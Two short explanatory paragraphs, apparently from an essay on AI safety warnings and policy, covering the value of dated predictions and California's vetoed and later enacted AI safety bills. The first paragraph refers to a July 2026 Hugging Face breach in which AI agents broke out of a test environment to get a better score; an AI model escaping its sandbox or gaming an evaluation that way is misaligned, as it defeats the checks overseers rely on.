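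A warning about superintelligence that gives no date can never quite be proven wrong. This protects the signers from embarrassment, but it also means they can't point to a prediction that came true. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, researchers who had specifically predicted that AI agents would break out of a test environment to get a better score were in a stronger position than those who had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

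A failed bill can help the next one. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a second bill by Wiener that drew on their report. The new law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out the first bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely.
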